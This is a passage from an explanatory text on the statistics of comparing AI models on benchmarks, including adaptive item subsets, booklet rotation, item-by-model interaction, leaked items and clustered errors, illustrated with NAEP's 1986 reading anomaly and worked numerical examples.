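The task is easier when many earlier models have answered the whole benchmark and only the new model gets a subset. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the items' properties from three-quarters of their models and tried short tests on the remaining models. On several benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, were enough to recover the full score. Each new model therefore had 97 to 99 percent fewer items to answer, but only because so many earlier models had answered them all.

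*Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has ten items with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0, and two models each answer half the items correctly. The model that passes seven of the first kind and three of the second gets an ability of 0.29, while the model that passes three of the first kind and seven of the second gets −0.29.

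To report accuracy instead, the evaluator can count the correct answers, add the predicted chance of passing each unanswered item, and divide by the total number of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes this method, called p-IRT. If a model passes 62 of 100 items and the fitted curves give it an average chance of 55 percent on the other 400, its estimated score is (62 + 220)/500, or 56.4 percent. The estimate is biased if the curves are wrong for that model.

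*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in much the same way that Kim's two-stage sampling corrects an LLM judge's scores. It predicts the missing scores from earlier models' results, then uses the predictions only to check whether the sampled items were unusually easy or hard.

Suppose the model passes 62 percent of its 100 items, and the predictions average 58 percent for those items and 55 percent for all 500. The sample appears to be three points easier than the full set, so the estimate for the full set is 59 percent. Unlike two-stage sampling, this method doesn't require running the model on the unanswered items. The correction again works even with poor predictions, if the evaluator chooses the items at random and the sample is large enough.

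On average across five benchmarks, the method needed about 45 percent of the items to match the precision of an ordinary average over 60 percent of them. When the sample was small, it narrowed the confidence intervals for single models by more than 20 percent. The saving is useful but much smaller than the 97 percent from adaptive tests, which depend on correct item response curves.

### The same items or different ones

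Fisch and colleagues also found that new models should all be tested on the same random subset if the aim is to compare them with each other, because the difficulty of the shared items then cancels out.

Suppose seven models each answer 100 items and pass about half, any two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across items, and the evaluator wants to generalize to a larger pool of similar items. The standard errors of the difference between two models' pass rates are about as follows.

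| Assignment | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The same 100 items for every model | 5.0 points |
| Seven-booklet plan, adjusted for difficulty | 5.7 points |
| Seven-booklet plan, raw averages | 6.5 points |
| Different items for every model | 7.1 points |

For a one-time ranking, giving every model the same subset is therefore simpler and more precise than rotating booklets.

Rotation is worth the loss of precision when the evaluator needs results on the whole benchmark. The seven-booklet plan covers about 233 items instead of 100, which makes it easier to report on many topics, find faulty items or estimate how hard items are for use in later tests.

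Some school testers combine the two approaches by giving every student a common set of items and rotating the rest. An evaluator with seven agents and 45 long tasks could have every agent run the same ten tasks, divide the other 35 into seven groups of five, and assign three groups to each agent so that any two agents share exactly one group. Each agent would run 25 tasks, any two agents would have 15 in common, and every task would be run by at least three agents.

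## When benchmark items are not interchangeable

An evaluator who gives models different items, or applies a ranking from one set of items to another, assumes that the items are exchangeable. Items that are hard for every model cause little trouble, because their difficulty cancels when models are compared on the same items. Items that favor particular models are a bigger problem, and balancing the design does not remove their effect.

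### Difficulty and item-by-model interaction

Suppose model A passes 90 percent of coding items and 50 percent of writing items, while model B passes 70 percent and 80 percent. The four rates average 72.5 percent. A's average is 2.5 points below that, and B's is 2.5 points above. Coding items are 7.5 points easier than average, and writing items are 7.5 points harder.

Adding these effects together predicts that A will pass 77.5 percent of coding items, but A passes 90 percent. The 12.5-point difference is item-by-model interaction, which is how much better or worse a model does on certain items than the added effects predict. The interaction is +12.5 points for A on coding and B on writing, and −12.5 points for A on writing and B on coding. Its size is five times the difference between either model and the average.

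If both models answer the same items, the greater difficulty of writing lowers both scores equally and cancels when they are compared, but the interaction between model and topic remains. B's five-point lead is the average of a 20-point deficit on coding and a 30-point lead on writing, so it does not describe either topic. UniCBE found large departures from the average lead on single items, though some of that was noise.

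In 1996, for example, NAEP gave American students two science tests, an older one for tracking long-term trends and a newer main one. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, compares the gaps between boys and girls on the two tests, using half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles as the unit. The median boy led the median girl by 0.34 units among 13-year-olds on the older test, but by only 0.13 among eighth graders on the main test. Kolen suggests that this may be partly because the older test relied more on multiple-choice questions. The two tests also sampled students differently, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

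### How the mix of items decides the winner

The table shows how A's and B's scores depend on the share of coding items.

| Coding share | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| 75% for A, 25% for B | 0.80 | 0.775 | A |
| 60% for both | 0.74 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 75% for both | 0.80 | 0.725 | A |

In the second row, A leads partly because it received more of the items it does well on. Giving both models the same items prevents this, but the winner still depends on the mix of items. If w is the share of coding items, A scores 0.5 + 0.4w and B scores 0.8 − 0.1w, so A leads when w is above 60 percent. The balance conditions don't determine what w should be, because they only concern how often models appear together, and benchmarks with 40 percent and 80 percent coding items can both satisfy them.

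Statistical correction does not avoid the choice either. Suppose A answers 75 coding items and 25 writing items, while B answers 50 of each. An additive model with a term for each topic compares A and B within topics, then takes a weighted average of the two gaps. Least squares weights each topic by n_A × n_B/(n_A + n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of items that each model answered. These weights depend only on the sample sizes, not on a judgment about how much each topic should count. They are 30 for coding and 16.7 for writing, so coding counts for 64 percent of the result and A comes out two points ahead.

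An incomplete plan can make this worse if each batch of items covers a single topic. Suppose the first batch in the seven-model plan, which only A, B and C take, is all coding, and A scores δ higher on coding than its general ability predicts. The arithmetic is the same as for a rater who favors A. A's lead over B grows by 3δ/7, compared with δ/7 if all seven models took all seven batches, so coding counts three times as much in that comparison as it would under equal weights. In educational testing, *Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessments* (2009) warns that poorly chosen designs can substantially bias estimates of both item properties and ability.

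### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's balanced booklets did not protect it from a well-known failure of exchangeability. The Educational Testing Service took over the assessment in 1983, introduced the booklets with the 1984 reading test, and reused questions from that test when it assessed reading again in 1986. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the estimated performance of 17-year-olds fell too sharply to be credible, while that of 9-year-olds fell by less and that of 13-year-olds rose slightly.

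NAEP's officials asked test publishers and state testing offices whether they had seen similar declines, and they had not. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the officials even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset the students.

*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ETS's first inquiry, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out changes in how NAEP gave the test, and concluded that their effect could not be measured from the existing data. The 1984 students had taken one version and the 1986 students another, so the effect of a change in the test could not be separated from a change in the students. The repeated questions were meant to link the two years, but they could do so only if each question was equally hard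 in both versions.

Several things had changed:

- **Position and neighbors.** The reading questions appeared in different places in the booklets. Some 1984 booklets had combined reading with writing, whereas the 1986 assessment covered reading along with mathematics, science and computer competence.
- **Timing and other questions.** Testing took place 22 days earlier in 1986, and students had to answer more questions about their backgrounds.

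The date and the background questions come from an outside panel, whose findings are reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988). The panel also found a much wider gap between low and high scorers in 1986 than in 1984. It suggested that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. If so, the changes interacted with reading ability and did not just make the test uniformly harder. One panelist, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought instead that the declines were real and that a shift away from phonics might have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Most of the panel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a drop.

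In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of its reading test to samples of students, so any difference between versions, apart from chance, had to come from the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analyzed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The steep drops in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Even so, the 1986 results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to publish them. Zwick and colleagues advised keeping the measure the same when measuring change.

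Balance within each year could not have prevented the error, because rotating the item groups through the booklets made the 1986 students comparable with one another but did not make the 1986 booklets comparable with those from 1984.

NAEP later separated its long-term trend assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures, from a main assessment that could change. According to NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008), the program prefers to link two tests by giving them to equivalent samples of students rather than assuming that shared items are equally hard in both.

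For example, suppose moving some questions to the end of a test booklet lowers their pass rate from 70 to 64 percent. An analyst who uses those questions to link the old and new versions of the test will conclude that students have become six percentage points worse. Giving each version to a random half of the same population shows that the change in the booklet caused the drop.

An AI model's results can also depend on the instructions, tools or time limit. An evaluator who changes any of these can run the same models under the old and new conditions. If every model drops by six points, adding six points to each new score corrects for the change. If one drops by two and another by ten, the new conditions favor the first, and adding the same number to both scores would not make the old and new rankings comparable.

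### Questions that share a source text

Reading benchmarks often ask several questions about the same passage, and coding benchmarks may take several tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands a passage can get every question about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less evidence than ten questions on different passages.

If each passage has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between the models' differences on two questions about the same passage, the variance of the average difference is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

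1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose model A leads model B by six percentage points on 500 questions, ten on each of 50 passages, and the difference in score on each question (1, 0 or −1) has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the lead would be statistically significant. But if differences on the same passage have a correlation ρ of 0.2, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The 500 questions then give about as much precision as 179 independent ones, the standard error rises to 4.5 points, and the lead is no longer significant.

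| Passages | Questions per passage | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.7 points |

Writing more questions about the same passages helps little, whereas adding passages helps a lot.

The evaluator can compute a clustered standard error without knowing ρ. She subtracts the average difference from the difference on each question, adds up the results within each passage, and squares each passage's total. She then adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions. This method works well with many passages but tends to understate the uncertainty with only a few.

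Education researchers had the same problem with students from the same school. *The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) describes a 1965 survey that aimed to test a million students and sampled whole grades within schools. Standard errors based on random sampling of individual students were inappropriate, and the sample was so large that even tiny differences looked significant. NAEP adopted the jackknife, which estimates uncertainty by leaving out parts of the sample in turn and measuring how much the result changes. For a reading benchmark, the evaluator would leave out one passage at a time.

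The balanced booklets also reduced this error. Under NAEP's earlier design, everyone in a session took the same booklet. Rotating booklets within a session spread each item across more schools, with fewer students answering it in each school.

### Items that a model has already seen

An item that has leaked into every model's training data may simply become easier for all of them, but a leak to only one model gives that model an advantage unrelated to general ability.

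Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used unchanged in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because students had heard about acid rain in the news and not because they had learned more science, so it no longer measured the same thing.

Suppose A and B would each pass 60 percent of a 500-item benchmark, but A has trained on 100 of the items and now passes 95 percent of those. A's overall score rises to 67 percent. If the items are independent and the standard deviation is again 0.6, A's seven-point lead is more than two and a half standard errors above zero. Adding more items with the same share of leaks would make the false lead look more certain. Comparing A with every other model equally often would give it the same advantage over all of them.

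Training on closely related material can also help, as Singh and colleagues found with Chatbot Arena data.

If the evaluator knows which items leaked, the remedy is to drop them for every model, because dropping them only for A could leave A with an easier or harder set than B.

When the leaked items are unknown, the evaluator can write new items and see whether A's lead shrinks. If A leads by seven points on the old items but not at all on the new ones, the leak is a plausible explanation. But with 200 new items, the standard error of the change in A's lead is about five points, so a seven-point change would not be significant. An even chance of detecting it would require about 650 new items. The new items also have to resemble the old ones in topic and style, since A might do worse on them just because they contain less coding.

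### Items that every strong model passes

Suppose two strong models, A and B, pass the same 400 items in a 500-item benchmark. On the other 100, A passes 60 and B passes 50. A's lead on those 100 items is ten points, with a standard error of about seven points if the models disagree on half of them. Over all 500 items, the lead is two points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The lead is about 1.4 standard errors either way, so the 400 easy items cost money to run without helping to separate the two models.

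Items that both models almost always pass don't favor either one, but they can change what the ranking measures. If a benchmark is half coding and half writing, and both models pass at least 98 percent of the coding items, coding can contribute at most one percentage point to the overall gap. The ranking then depends almost entirely on writing.

NAEP had a related problem in 1984, when many students answered every reading question correctly. *The NAEP Primer* notes that the software did not estimate scores for these students or for those who did worse than guessing. Leaving them out would have biased the group averages, so NAEP developed a method that uses a range of plausible scores for each student. An AI leaderboard that uses item response theory needs a similar solution for a model that passes every item.

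Removing easy items saves money when all the models under test are strong, as in Ndzomga's proposal to keep only tasks of medium difficulty, but easy items are still useful for telling weaker models apart. The evaluator should select items within each topic and keep the topic weights fixed, because removing items that the models already pass could otherwise eliminate most of the coding items and change what the benchmark measures.

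### Which remedies restore a fair comparison

Random assignment of items prevents systematic bias, since every model is equally likely to get the items that suit it. But a particular sample can still favor one model by chance. If A and B answer the same 100 items, drawn from a pool that is half coding, the sample could contain 60 coding items, and B's expected five-point lead would disappear.

Balance within each topic prevents such accidents by fixing how many coding and writing items each model gets. The table shows the standard error of the gap between A and B with 100 items per model, assuming the two models' results are independent within each topic.

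| Assignment | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Different random items for each model | 6.3 points |
| The same random items for both models | 6.5 points |
| 50 coding and 50 writing items for each model | 6.0 points |

Sharing items normally improves a comparison, but it doesn't here because A's better topic is B's worse one. Fixing the mix of topics also gains little, since most of the error comes from having only 100 items. Balance within topics matters more with an incomplete plan. The evaluator can run a separate copy of the seven-block plan for each topic, so that every pair of models appears together equally often on coding and equally often on writing.

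Both methods make the comparison fair for the benchmark's own mix of items, but they don't correct for leaked items and can't show whether the mix is suitable.

Clustered standard errors correct the estimate of uncertainty but leave every score unchanged, so they can't fix an unfair comparison. If model A leads because it has seen some of the items, clustering will widen the margin of error, but the estimated lead will still be wrong.

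Ranking models separately by topic restores a fair comparison without anyone having to choose weights, and it can give a clearer answer than an overall score. With 50 items per topic, A leads by 20 points on coding, with a standard error of 7.7, and B leads by 30 points on writing, with a standard error of 9.1. Both leads are significant, although B's overall lead of five points is not. *The NAEP Primer* describes a similar approach in the 1986 mathematics report, which had separate scales for areas such as measurement and geometry as well as a combined score. However, each topic has fewer items, and an evaluator who tests a pair of equally good models on 20 topics should expect about one false difference at the 5 percent level.

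A single ranking needs explicit topic weights. If 90 percent of a company's prompts involve coding, A scores 0.86 for that company and B scores 0.71. The evaluator can calculate these scores from a benchmark that is half coding, as long as both models have answered items on both topics. However, the standard error is then 7.0 points, compared with 5.6 if 90 of the 100 items had been coding. When the intended use is known in advance, it is better to sample items in the same proportions as that use. Lee found that this allocation is also the safest when the evaluator doesn't know where the models differ.

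Sometimes no single set of weights suits everyone. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which gives each model a probability of selection and sets the probabilities to maximize the lowest win rate across groups. It adapts the maximal lottery, which sets the probabilities so that the chosen model wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, a maximal lottery can handle models that beat each other in cycles. They add the robust version because a maximal lottery's result can change sharply with the mix of prompts.

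One study divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) into four groups by prompt language. The maximal lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro when the votes were pooled. The robust lottery selected it only 36.3 percent of the time, DeepSeek R1 29.7 percent, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27.4 percent and Claude Opus 4 6.7 percent. The best model for the pooled votes was therefore not the safest choice for every language group.

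In the coding and writing example, A wins 60 percent of coding comparisons with B, and B wins 65 percent of writing comparisons with A, counting ties as half a win. Always using B gives a worst-case win rate of 40 percent, against A on coding. Choosing A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent raises the worst case to 44 percent. But this mix is useful only when nobody knows the topic in advance. A user who knows the topic can pick A for coding and B for writing, for a win rate of at least 50 percent against either model.
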